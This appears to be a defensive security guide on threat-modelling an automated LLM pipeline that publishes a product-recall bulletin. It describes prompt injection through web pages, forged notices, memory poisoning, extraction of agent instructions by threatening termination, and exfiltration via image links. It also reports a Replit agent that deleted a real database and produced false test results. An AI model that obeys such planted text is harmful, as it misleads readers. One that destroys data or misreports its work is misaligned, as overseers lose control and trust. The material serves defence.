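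SecureFlag recommends rate limits to slow this kind of probing, and the bulletin's schedule already provides one. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, warns that early detection is critical because attackers increasingly map a system's logic, tools and safeguards before they attack. But detecting the probing is harder than slowing it. A chatbot's operator can look for one account sending many strange prompts, while the bulletin's operator sees only web pages, and an attacker can test with a harmless change, such as an unusual word in the description of a genuine recall.

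The list of records that the software rejected is probably the best place to look. One malformed record means little, but five from the same forum thread in a week deserve attention. The operator can also publish less about the pipeline's decisions. Readers need a link to the official notice, but they don't need to know which forum the Collector reads or why it held an entry back.

### When the bulletin confirms itself

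A pipeline that publishes an error can later collect it as evidence that the error is true. On Monday the bulletin reports the forged pushchair recall. On Tuesday a consumer news site rewrites the entry without naming its source, and on Wednesday the Collector fetches that article. The Analyst now has two sources for the recall, although both go back to one forum post.

The loop can also defeat a 90-day expiry limit on stored records if any new page counts as confirmation. Suppose new copies of the false recall appear on monitored sites at random, on average once every 60 days. The chance that none appears within 90 days is e^(−90/60), or 22%, so the false record has a 78% chance of being renewed before its first expiry date.

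Skipping pages that cite the bulletin misses copies that don't credit it. To catch more of these, the operator can refuse to count a page as independent confirmation if the Collector first saw it after the bulletin reported the recall, unless the page belongs to a regulator or the manufacturer. The software should use the Collector's own record of when it first saw the text, because the date on a page may be wrong. This rule will discard some genuine confirmations from news sites, but an official notice can replace them.

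A reference number in each entry also helps to identify copies, because a site that republishes entries automatically will probably keep the number, while a journalist who rewrites the story will drop it.

If staff correct the error by deleting the false record, the Analyst will treat the next copy of the article as a new recall. The store should instead keep the record and mark it as retracted. Software can then reject later copies unless an official notice appears. This exception is needed because the maker might later recall that pushchair for a real fault.

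### Finding out late

With a chatbot, the person who asked the question may notice an odd answer at once. The bulletin's operator depends on logs, automatic checks and complaints. Several organisations have published automated output that nobody on their own staff had checked:

- Apple's iPhones summarised news alerts automatically and displayed the summaries under the publishers' names. In December 2024 one of them falsely reported, under the BBC's name, that a murder suspect had shot himself. The BBC complained, and more false summaries followed in early January. Apple suspended the feature for news apps on 16 January 2025, about five weeks after the first complaint.
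- The Los Angeles Times began adding AI-written counterpoints to its opinion pieces on 3 March 2025, without editors vetting them first. Within about a day it removed one from a column on the Ku Klux Klan, after journalists pointed out that the text seemed to play down the group's racism.
- An attacker inserted a destructive prompt into the code of Amazon's Q coding agent. OWASP reports that Amazon unknowingly published it in an official update, which affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it. The prompt failed to work as the attacker intended.

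Outsiders noticed the first two errors quickly because many people read those publishers and some had a strong reason to object. A small recall bulletin has fewer people watching it. Errors that nobody discovers are never documented, so these delays are probably shorter than typical ones. Apple's case shows that a quick complaint doesn't guarantee a quick correction. The bulletin needs a named person who can stop the Publisher the same morning.

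Complaints expose some errors more reliably than others. The maker of the pushchair will object to a false recall as soon as its sales staff hear about it. A wrong model number is less likely to produce a complaint. If five of the bulletin's 5,000 subscribers own the heater and each has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting the mistake, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. An omitted recall will probably produce no complaints.

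Counting the entries each day would catch only large failures. If the number of recalls varies at random around 20, a day with six or fewer would occur about once in ten years, so it should trigger an alarm. But a day with 15 or fewer would occur about once a week, so losing five recalls would look normal. A better check is to have ordinary software compare the published bulletin with the regulators' databases every afternoon and list anything missing. This limits the delay to less than a day for recalls in those databases.

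Logs help staff find the cause of an error and any related errors. OWASP recommends detailed, cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter afterwards, and in one of its scenarios an attacker exploits weak logging to hide fraudulent payments. The bulletin's log should include the source of each published sentence, the LLM version and the Checker's decision, so staff who find one wrong model number can look up everything else that the same LLM version produced. The agents shouldn't be able to edit this log.

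Larry Maccherone of Lumenize argues in ReversingLabs' article that security for agents should depend less on approval steps and more on detecting failures quickly and finding their exact cause. He has a point about the bulletin, because its operator can't foresee every strange page. But detection comes after publication, when staff can't retrieve an email from 5,000 inboxes.

Each channel therefore needs its own correction. Staff can edit the website immediately, but they have to send the mailing list a second message with the correction in the subject line. They should change the old feed entry and also publish a new one, because a shop's agent that reads only new entries would otherwise miss the correction.

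### What a human reviewer can catch

A person who reads each bulletin before release would notice a recall of all bicycles, a stray remark from the Writer or a strange refund link. They would probably miss a wrong digit in a model number unless they opened the source, and a forged notice might fool them even if they did. They also can't tell from a draft that something has been left out.

Checking 20 entries against their sources at three minutes each takes an hour a day. The bulletin would also have to wait until someone is at work, perhaps until 10:00. For most recalls a four-hour delay matters little, since people have often owned the product for months.

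If the volume grows to 200 entries, the same check takes ten hours, and a reviewer who still has only one hour must decide on each entry in 18 seconds. Most entries will be correct, so approving them quickly will usually seem justified. OWASP warns that attackers can cause this overload deliberately by giving reviewers too many tasks and too little time, or by hiding important information in the interface. The bulletin's reviewer should therefore see the saved source passage beside each entry, not only the Writer's version.

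OWASP's remedy is to automate low-risk decisions and send people the high-risk ones. Suppose a reviewer who checks all 20 entries catches half the errors. Now suppose software holds back only the two riskiest entries, which contain 60% of the errors, and a less hurried reviewer catches 80% of those. The reviewer then catches 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of all errors and, at five minutes an entry, needs ten minutes a day instead of an hour. These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on how well the software picks the risky entries.

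OWASP suggests adjusting the amount of human oversight according to risk, confidence and context. A model's own confidence is a poor guide, because in tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues, models overrated their answers after successful attacks. The bulletin's rules should use facts that an attacker can't easily change. For example, the software could hold any entry that lacks an official source or contains a link outside the approved list, and any regulator's notice that the Analyst labelled a repeat even though its text had changed.

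An attacker might still try to fill the queue with forged forum notices. The software can prevent this by discarding forum claims that have no official notice behind them before they reach the reviewer. It also needs a rule for entries that nobody has reviewed by the deadline. Publishing them automatically would make the review pointless, but holding a regulator's warning about a burning heater could leave people in danger. The software can instead publish a short notice taken directly from the regulator's database, with a link to the original, and leave the Writer's version in the queue.

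The operator could also publish the three versions of the bulletin at different times. The website can go live at 06:00, because staff can correct it later, and the email can wait until someone has looked at the held entries and read the rest.

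## Designs that limit what a misled agent can do

OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications advises developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. According to *OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10*, a post by the security vendor Mend, the project's leaders want the surrounding system built so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. Filters and training make the recall bulletin's Extractor less likely to obey a hidden instruction. The designs below assume it has obeyed one and limit what can happen next.

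### Why a fixed task helps

An email assistant needs tools to send, forward and delete messages, because its user might ask for any of these. If the user tells the assistant to do whatever an email requests, the email's text has to determine the assistant's actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes such tasks as a fundamental limitation of designs that keep outside text away from planning.

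The bulletin has no such tasks. A web page never has a legitimate reason to change the order of the steps or the email's recipients, so the operator can forbid both without losing a feature. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, but they think an agent built for one application can. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

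The bulletin can't follow the rule completely because it has to publish something based on strangers' pages, but its operator can limit what those pages can change.

### A plan fixed before the first page

Plan-then-execute is one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The agent reads its user's request and writes a list of tool calls before it reads anything else. Tool results can fill in blanks in later calls but can't add calls. If a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss, an instruction hidden in a calendar entry could change the email's text but not its recipient.

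The bulletin's fixed schedule already serves as most of such a plan, apart from the Collector's choice of which links to follow.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to work out when an agent should lose a dangerous tool. In one example, an agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret. If it loses its sending tool only after reading both, an instruction hidden in the email can make it send the secret first. If it loses the tool between the two, it can still leak private data that was in its memory from the start. Removing the tool before the agent reads the email prevents both leaks, however the model behaves, provided that each injection triggers a single call. The proofs cover leaks from single agents, so they don't show that the bulletin is safe from false entries, but the rule of removing dangerous tools before an agent reads untrusted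 text still applies to the bulletin's tools.

A Collector that lost web access before reading its first page could never fetch the second. The operator can avoid this by replacing the Collector with an ordinary program that downloads all 200 pages before any model reads them. The program can follow links from a regulator's index page as long as they stay on the regulator's site. The only loss is that the bulletin can no longer draw on unexpected sites.

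A fixed plan can still contain branches, and a page can influence which one runs. If a page gets a new recall labelled as a repeat, the pipeline suppresses the recall even though the page added no step to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering.

### Code that decides on tool calls

In Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. CaMeL turns this into a working system in which the privileged model writes a short Python program from the user's request (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when outside text needs interpreting. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and checks the operator's policies before every tool call.

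A policy for the bulletin might prohibit publishing any link that came from a forum. The operator wouldn't need the privileged model, because engineers could write the program once and test it.

Tracking has gaps, though. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a leak that CaMeL misses because it occurs on a branch the program doesn't take. Omissions would be a similar problem for the bulletin's operator, who couldn't use labels on published values to find out why a recall never appeared.

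CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL system and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent fetched the data, and the coordinating agent summarized it in a request to the third, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it obeyed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

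They also prove that protecting each agent individually can't guarantee the safety of the whole system if any tool returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that some user request will make one agent pass a tool's output into another's instructions. The bulletin takes no new requests, so its engineers can inspect its few hand-offs and keep records out of the instructions. But the Writer still has to read the records to describe them, so a hostile sentence in a record can influence the draft even if the records arrive through a separate data channel.

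In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show why separating instructions from data isn't enough. They disguised hostile text as trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against leading agent defences, while forged data succeeded up to 50.0%.

### Keys that match what an agent reads

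*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents reading untrusted content have no credentials in their environment and no general network access. The Extractor still needs to reach its model provider, so its container could have a network route only to a small relay program that adds the API key and forwards requests to the provider. Code running in the container would then find no key and could send data only to the relay.

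A model shouldn't decide who has access to what. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a control from the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard that leaves such decisions to application logic or a policy engine. The database permissions that stop the Analyst from deleting records are one example.

Separate keys limit what a misled agent can do directly, but the Extractor's text still reaches the Publisher, which has other keys. The operator therefore also needs to limit what the Extractor can pass on.

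### A reader that returns only typed fields

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) lets a quarantined model return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. None of these can hold an instruction written by an attacker. The design also keeps lists of returned values short, because a long series of numbers could encode a message.

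In one shopping agent, a quarantined model reads each product review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The agent that makes the purchase sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. A hostile review can result in a low score for the product, but it can't pass an instruction to that agent to buy something else.

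The table compares this design with CaMeL. The CaMeL rows give averages over five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the change in completed tasks on a separate benchmark without attacks.

| Design and task | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed fields, shopping | 31.7% | 0.0% | +0.6 points |
| Typed fields, scheduling meetings | 63.0% | 0.0% | +1.0 points |
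| Typed fields, fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0.0% | −23.3 points |
| CaMeL in each agent | 12.9% | 0.2% | −21.6 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9% | 0.0% | −24.8 points |

Jacob and colleagues used one fixed injection text for each task, which would normally be weak evidence. Here, though, the protection doesn't depend on the wording, because a whole number can't contain a sentence. The CaMeL averages hide large differences between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, while none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against stronger, adaptive attacks.

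The small gains in usefulness, three more purchases out of 500 and one more meeting out of 100, are probably noise. The loss in bug fixing is real. The agents fixed 42 fewer bugs out of 180 because bug reports contain details that didn't fit the typed fields. CaMeL's loss was smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL lost less than one point more. Some of the loss occurs because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it. The bulletin's engineers can look at real output first, so they should lose less.

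*Twin Agent* (2026) notes that passing on more information from the reader increases the risk, while passing on too little makes the system less useful. Most of a recall notice fits into fixed fields, but some notices contain an important detail that doesn't, such as that the recall covers only heaters sold before March. The operator could add fields for the first and last sale dates. Each such detail needs its own field, and Jacob and colleagues report that their bug-fixing design took considerable testing.

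### The rebuilt Extractor

The rebuilt Extractor reads one page per session, has no tools, and returns either "no recall" or a record, so a hostile page can corrupt only its own record. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this arrangement map-reduce. If the operator's instructions are 1,000 tokens long, repeating them for 200 pages a day uses 200,000 tokens, which costs 40 cents at $2 per million.

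| Field | What the Extractor may return | What ordinary software does |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One of 40 product types, and a model number of up to 30 letters, digits and hyphens | Checks that the model number is on the page |
| Maker | One of 500 known makers, or "not listed" | Sends "not listed" to staff |
| Date | Year, month and day as numbers | Rejects impossible and future dates |
| Hazard | One of 12 hazards, or "other" | Sends "other" to staff |
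| Source | Nothing | Fills in the address it fetched the page from |

The old remedy field becomes a choice between refund, repair, replacement and disposal. Every field the Extractor fills also needs a "not stated" option, so the model isn't forced to invent an answer. *SPA* (2026) similarly instructs its quarantined model to report failure when it can't complete the task from the text.

Software fills in the source field because a model can misread where data begins and ends. Choi and colleagues planted text that looked like the end of one record and the start of another. An ordinary parser treats the planted text as part of the original record, but models often took it for a new one, even when software had altered the punctuation to prevent this. The attack worked 31.3–43.3% of the time on JSON, a common data format, across six models. A forum post could imitate a regulator's record in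 this way, and an Extractor that filled in its own source field might then name the regulator as the source.

The model number is the weakest field, because 30 characters with hyphens can spell out a short command. Checking that it appears on the page doesn't help when the attacker wrote the page. The software can instead give the Writer a placeholder and insert the real number after the Writer finishes. The Analyst and the Checker don't need to read the number either, because ordinary code can compare model numbers.

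Without model numbers and the catch-all options, the fields allow 40 × 500 × 365 × 12 × 4, or about 350 million, different records for dates within one year. Each is a statement about a recall, not an instruction or a link.

| Attack | Result with the rebuilt Extractor |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent refund link | Ends, because no field can hold a link |
| Script that runs in a reader's browser | Ends, because no field can hold code |
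| Instruction addressed to the Writer or the Checker | Ends, because they see only typed fields and placeholders |
| Forum post that claims to be a regulator's notice | Can't change the source field |
| Forged pushchair recall | Survives |
| False date | Survives |
| Instruction to report no recall | Survives |

The rebuild also changes how the Rule of Two applies to the later agents, because they no longer read text written by strangers. This holds only if the operator also converts the store. Otherwise, records saved before the rebuild will still contain free text, and a hostile sentence in one of them could reach the Writer whenever the Analyst retrieves it.

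Suppose an editor complains that "brake failure" tells parents too little, and an engineer turns the hazard field back into free text. Any sentence now passes the format check, so the attacks that the rebuild stopped can return through this field. The text could give the Writer an instruction, or imitate a second record so that a genuine heater recall appears to be followed by a recall of the rival's pushchair. A limit of 200 characters wouldn't prevent this, because even 26 letters and a space allow about 10^286 texts of that length, many of which are commands.

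The software could use a placeholder here too, and insert the hazard text after the Writer has finished. That would protect the models but not the readers, who might see a sentence telling them to phone a fraudster for their refund. A better compromise is to copy hazard descriptions word for word from regulators' sites, and to publish only the hazard category for descriptions from other sources.

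The false date still gets through because the software can check that 3 March is a real date, but not that the recall happened then. If the bulletin lists only recalls from the past month, a heater maker can keep a new recall out by dating its notice two years earlier. A hidden instruction telling the Extractor to return the wrong year could have the same effect. Prompt injection therefore still works on the rebuilt Extractor, but it achieves little that a false statement on the page couldn't.

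A stricter format cannot remove the data's influence on the model's output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that if a model acts on data, its output must reflect that data, so only an independent source can expose a false date.

### Guard agents

Another approach leaves the Extractor unchanged and adds models to screen its input or judge its output. In a test on two older models, teams of guard agents reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 30% on ChatGLM and 20% on Llama 2 to zero on both.

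The test used 400 attack instances based on 55 different attacks, all of which arrived through user input, which the bulletin doesn't have. It also appears that no attacker rewrote the attempts that the guards caught. If the 30% applied evenly, the guards had to stop only about 16 different attacks, because the rest of the 55 already failed on ChatGLM without them.

Tests with fixed attacks are much less informative about guards than about typed fields, because a guard has to recognise each attack. Dongol cites research by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that a detector makes attacks harder, since the attacker has to deceive two models instead of one, but it can't guarantee that every attack fails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further and conjectures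 that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data.

A guard could still help the rebuilt Extractor, which remains vulnerable to an instruction to report no recall. The guard could read each page in a separate session and answer only yes or no to whether it contains text addressed to AI systems. Software would hold back any page that got a yes. If an attacker fools the guard into answering no, the bulletin is no worse off than it would be without a guard. The main drawback is false alarms. At the 2.3% false-alarm rate of the filter in the six-agent study, the guard would hold back about five of the 200 pages every day, and some of them might be genuine recalls.

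### How far these designs are in use

There is little public evidence that organisations use these designs in production. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) claims that most production agents rely on a defensive prompt or a homemade list of permitted actions, but it gives no figures and promotes Microsoft's own alternative, FIDES. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes that apply the same approach to GitHub Copilot CLI and MCP.

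FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before a tool runs. Once untrusted text enters the context, everything that follows in the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes it. A publishing tool that refused untrusted content would therefore never send the bulletin, so the operator would have to allow untrusted content and write other checks for the draft. FIDES can also ask a person to approve a blocked call, but nobody is there to do so at 05:00. Another risk is that if a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its data as trusted and public by default.

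Microsoft suggests that developers can do without FIDES if the worst an agent can do is give a wrong answer, not take a wrong action. That distinction doesn't work for the bulletin, which emails its answers to 5,000 people.

The rebuilt Extractor needs no experimental framework. Jacob and colleagues enforced their typed fields with structured outputs, which most model providers already offer, and the remaining checks are ordinary code. Before switching, the operator can reuse the notices staff labelled by hand to measure the old Extractor's error rate, and count how often the new one loses a detail that affects safety.

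## A worked threat model and a ranking of the categories

OWASP ranks its categories for every kind of application that uses a language model, so its order is at best a rough guide for a pipeline with no user. The recall bulletin's operator can rank the same categories for their own system. The scores below are for the bulletin as first built, before the redesigns and extra checks.

### Three questions and two scores

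The operator answers three questions about each category, in this order:

1. Does an outsider have a path? It could run through a web page, a feed or a supplier. A failure that needs no attacker also counts. If there is no path, the category gets no score, but the operator writes down why, because a later change could open one.
2. Which safeguard did the missing user take away? A user might have confirmed an action or noticed an odd answer. Losing that person mostly raises the likelihood.
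3. What damage is within reach? This means the worst plausible result given the tools and keys of the agents involved.

The answers lead to two scores from 1 to 5.

| Score | Likelihood of harm | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in ten years | Staff lose time, but nobody else suffers |
| 2 | At least once in ten years | The operator loses money or a day's bulletin |
| 3 | At least once a year | Readers see an error that endangers nobody |
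| 4 | At least once a month | One entry endangers someone or accuses a safe product, or outsiders get private data |
| 5 | At least once a week | The harm can reach most readers or ruin the store |

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a score for ranking the categories. With 20 recalls a day, the Extractor produces 7,300 records a year. At the 1% error rate used earlier, 73 of them are wrong, more than one a week, so misinformation gets a 5 for likelihood. A wrong model number can leave someone using a dangerous heater, so it gets a 4 for impact and a score of 20.

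The steps on the scales are uneven, so a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the danger of a 10. A threat rated 3 for likelihood happens ten times as often as one rated 2, while a 5 happens about four times as often as a 4. Multiplication also gives a weekly nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a disaster that happens less than once a decade (1 × 5), so the operator should look at every category with an impact of 5, whatever its total. Adding the scores of different categories makes no sense, because one fraudulent link can involve three of them. The operator can use the scores to put work in order, and has to give a reason for each number, which a colleague can then dispute.

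### Chains that a list misses

A list treats each weakness separately, but an attack can combine steps that look harmless one at a time. Schneider's *Every Component Passed Review* describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Researchers sent an email containing invisible instructions. When the user later asked for a summary of recent emails, Copilot read the instructions and built an image link containing private text, and the browser leaked that text by loading the image. The email intake, the retrieval step, the model call and the tool connections had all passed review. Copilot read the email only when the user asked for a summary, whereas the bulletin's scheduler starts the reading every morning.

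An attack graph can show how such steps connect. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) generates such graphs from facts and rules. The facts describe the system, including which agent passes its output to which, and the known weaknesses of each agent's model. The rules state what an attacker can achieve when certain facts hold. MulVAL, a program that security researchers also use for computer networks, combines the facts and rules into a graph.

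Their first case is a trip planner with three agents in a line. One extracts the destination from a traveller's request, another researches it on the web, and the last writes the itinerary. The attacker slips an instruction into the request telling the planner to favour a certain blog, where invisible text recommends a bar in Palermo. The itinerary then sends the traveller to a location of the attacker's choosing. Three rules describe the attack:

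- The first agent is open to prompt injection if it takes user input, its model has a known weakness and nothing cleans the input.
- The research agent is open to excessive agency if it receives the first agent's output, its model has a known weakness and it can reach the internet.
- The itinerary agent is open to misinformation if it receives the research agent's output, its model has a known weakness and it writes the final answer.

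Each rule needs the result of the one before, so removing a single fact breaks the chain. Cleaning the request would break it. An ordinary distance check would too, because the bar's coordinates in the paper are in Austria, about 1,000 km north of Palermo, but the graph doesn't include such a check.

The second case is an email responder with five agents. The attacker sent test emails, saw that only some got replies, and inferred that the system had a filter. The next email threatened an agent with termination and told it to include its own instructions in its output. The drafting agent mailed those instructions back to the attacker. Another email got it to search the inbox for confidential messages and send back their senders, subjects and opening words.

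The graph for this case starts with an injection into the agent that takes the user's request, although the hostile text arrived by email. If the operator cleaned every request, the graph would show no attack, even though hostile emails were still arriving. The problem is worse for the bulletin, because none of its agents takes user input. Both sets of rules would produce an empty graph, which an operator could easily mistake for a sign that the pipeline is safe. The operator needs a different first rule: an agent is exposed if it reads text a stranger can write or the output of an agent that does. This is a small change, because ATAG already has facts for internet content and stored memory.

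With that rule, a graph of the bulletin can include the heater maker whose mild notice causes the Analyst to label a regulator's later warning as a repeat. The attack depends on four facts: the Collector reads the maker's website, the Analyst saves records without a second source, the Analyst treats records with the same maker and model number as repeats, and the Writer leaves out repeats. Someone going through the ten categories might well question the second fact, but would be less likely to question the last, because leaving out repeats is a sensible feature.

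Some chains start without an attacker. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies* describes an expenses system in which the model invents a rule, the document search returns text that seems to support it, and the agent approves a claim on that basis. The site ranks this as the most dangerous pattern in that system, though it is a plausible scenario and not a recorded incident.

ATAG's evidence is weak too. Both graphs contained the attacks that Gandhi and colleagues had carried out, but they wrote the rules to describe those attacks, so this doesn't show that the method would find an unknown chain. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The risk score is also a poor fit for the bulletin, because it multiplies an attack's success rate by the agent's number of connections to other agents. The Publisher is connected only to the Checker, so it would get a low score, although it is the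 agent that emails 5,000 people.

Schneider prefers attack trees, which put one harm at the top and branch into the steps an attacker needs, some required together and others alternatives. To find harms worth analysing this way, he suggests writing them as an adversary's wish, such as "As a heater maker, I want the regulator's warning labelled as a repeat, so that shops keep selling my heater."

A tree with rates attached also lets the operator compare controls before building them. Suppose a false recall can reach the bulletin by five independent routes, with these invented chances per year: a forum post (30%), a news article (20%), a bad stored record (10%), a stolen website token (2%) and a malicious package (2%). The chance of at least one false recall in a year is

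1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 52%

Preventing all token theft reduces this to 51%. Requiring an official notice for every recall reduces it to about 10%, if that stops 90% of the cases on the first three routes. Schneider calls such a control a choke point because it covers several routes.

*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts attack trees from an application's source code, producing an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps. A panel consisting mostly of language models rated the threats and trees between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. Only 29% of the matches between attack steps and catalogued techniques were defensible, so every technique number in such a draft needs checking. The paper calls for expert review before production use, and reading 240 steps at two minutes each takes eight hours.

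### The ranking

The table assumes that the Analyst finds past records by matching maker and model number exactly. A forged notice counts as misinformation when the bulletin repeats it, and as poisoning when the stored record distorts a later bulletin.

Most of the matches between T numbers and LLM categories follow links in OWASP's agentic catalogue, converted from the 2025 numbering. The catalogue's threat descriptions don't link T9 or T15 to any LLM category, so those two matches are a judgment. Operators should name the catalogue when citing a T number, because in Agentic Threat Modeling's cases T16 means inconsistent model behaviour and T17 means outdated stored rules, whereas OWASP uses them for protocol abuse and supply chain compromise.

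| Place | Category | T numbers | Likelihood × impact | Main reason | Against OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation (LLM07) | T5, T15 | 5 × 4 = 20 | About 73 wrong records a year, and nobody reads the bulletin first | Up 6 |
| 2 | Indirect prompt injection (LLM01) | T6 | 3 × 5 = 15 | An attacker can try every morning, and one link reaches every subscriber | Down 1 |
| 3 | Data and model poisoning (LLM05) | T1, T12 | 3 × 4 = 12 | The Analyst saves false records, and some later hide a real recall | Up 2 |
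| 4= | Excessive agency (LLM03) | T2, T3, T13 | 2 × 5 = 10 | The Analyst can overwrite the store | Down 1 |
| 4= | Supply chain (LLM04) | T17 | 2 × 5 = 10 | One malicious package can read all six agents' keys | Same |
| 4= | Improper output handling (LLM10) | T11, if agents run code | 2 × 5 = 10 | A script copied from a page can run in visitors' browsers | Up 6 |
| 7 | Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) | T9 | 2 × 4 = 8 | The store is mostly public, but the mailing key opens 5,000 addresses | Down 5 |
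| 8 | Unbounded consumption (LLM06) | T4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | A huge page or a redrafting loop costs money or one bulletin | Down 2 |
| 9 | Hidden context exposure (LLM08) | None | 3 × 1 = 3 | The Writer may print an instruction, which by itself harms nobody | Down 1 |
| – | Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09) | T1, T12 | No path | The Analyst doesn't search by similarity | Drops out |
| – | Direct prompt injection (LLM01) | T6 | No path | No outsider can address the models | Drops out |

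If the Analyst did search by similarity, it would probably merge two similar heaters at least once a year. Vector and embedding weaknesses would then score 3 × 4 = 12 and share third place.

Sensitive information disclosure drops the most in the ranking. OWASP's second place may well be right for a company chatbot with access to customer files, but the bulletin has much less to leak.

Excessive agency falls by only one place, but even that goes against the advice of Michael Bargury of Zenity. In OWASP's release, he argues that enterprises should start with this risk because an agent's failure shows up in what it does with its tools. Most of the bulletin's harm involves no misuse of a tool, because the Publisher does its job correctly when it emails a wrong model number. The likelihood is 2 rather than 1 because agents can do serious damage without an attacker. OWASP describes a Replit coding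 agent that invented a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure.

Two of the placements depend on uncertain rates. The earlier illustration had 7.3 injection attempts a year, of which 1.5% to 20% reached readers. That means one success every nine years at the low end and about three every two years at the high end. The table uses the high end, because an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again. At the low end, indirect injection scores 10 and joins the group that includes excessive agency.

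Misinformation ranks first, ahead of indirect injection, only if its likelihood is at least 4, which means the Extractor produces at least 12 wrong records a year, or about one in 600. To show that the Extractor is more accurate than that, the operator would need to test it on about 1,800 notices without finding an error. An error-free test on 300 notices wouldn't be enough.

### Placements open to dispute

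False content outranks hidden instructions as a category, but mainly because misinformation includes the model's own mistakes. If attackers plant five forged notices a year and 66% get through, as in the earlier calculation for four agents, there would be about three false recalls a year. That gives forged notices a score of 3 × 4 = 12, below the 15 for hidden instructions. A forged notice harms one maker, while a fraudulent link can harm anyone on the mailing list.

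An operator who worries only about deliberate attacks should therefore deal with hidden instructions first. This no longer applies once the Extractor is rebuilt, because a hidden instruction then achieves little that a forged notice couldn't.

The argument for moving improper output handling up from last place is that the attacker and the victim are different people. If someone types a script into a chatbot and the reply runs in their own browser, they mostly harm themselves. In the bulletin, the script comes from a stranger's page and runs in the browser of everyone who opens the website. OWASP compares unchecked output to giving users indirect access to additional functionality, and here page authors gain that access.

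The argument against ranking this category so high is that the fix takes little work. Once the website's template escapes all text, the likelihood drops to 1, the score to 5 and the category to eighth place. The high ranking is a reason to fix the problem in the first week, after which it shouldn't need much attention.

Hidden context exposure falls by one place in the ranking when there is no conversation. An attacker can still get at the instructions without a chat window, as in ATAG, where an email responder leaked an agent's instructions in an automatic reply. The bulletin sends no replies, so an attacker would have to get the text past the Checker and into an issue that every subscriber can read. The impact score is also low partly because it excludes consequences counted under other categories. If a leaked rule helps the heater maker hide a recall, the harm is counted under poisoning.

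**Human manipulation** is still a threat, but it targets readers instead of users. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T15, an attacker makes a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user pays the wrong account. The equivalent here is a false refund link in the bulletin. The bulletin can't adapt its story to one person's doubts, as a chatbot can, but if 1% of the 5,000 subscribers follow the link, the attacker has 50 victims. Scored separately, this threat would get 3 × 5 = 15, the same as indirect injection, but it has no row of its own because it is the same event seen from the reader's side.

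### Four changes to the bulletin

A ranking applies to one design. The table shows the place of each category, with its score in brackets, after four changes made one at a time:

- The Analyst also reads customers' complaints from an internal database.
- The Extractor writes and runs its own scripts.
- An editor reads every draft before release.
- The website has a form where the public can report recalls.

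| Category | As built | Internal data | Code execution | Editor | Public form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1 (20) | 1 (20) | 1 (20) | 1 (16) | 1= (20) |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2 (15) | 2 (15) | 2= (15) | 3= (10) | 4 (15) |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 (12) | 3= (12) | 5= (12) | 2 (12) | 3 (16) |
| Excessive agency | 4= (10) | 5= (10) | 2= (15) | 3= (10) | 5= (10) |
| Supply chain | 4= (10) | 5= (10) | 7 (10) | 3= (10) | 5= (10) |
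| Improper output handling | 4= (10) | 5= (10) | 2= (15) | 3= (10) | 5= (10) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 7 (8) | 3= (12) | 5= (12) | 7 (8) | 8= (8) |
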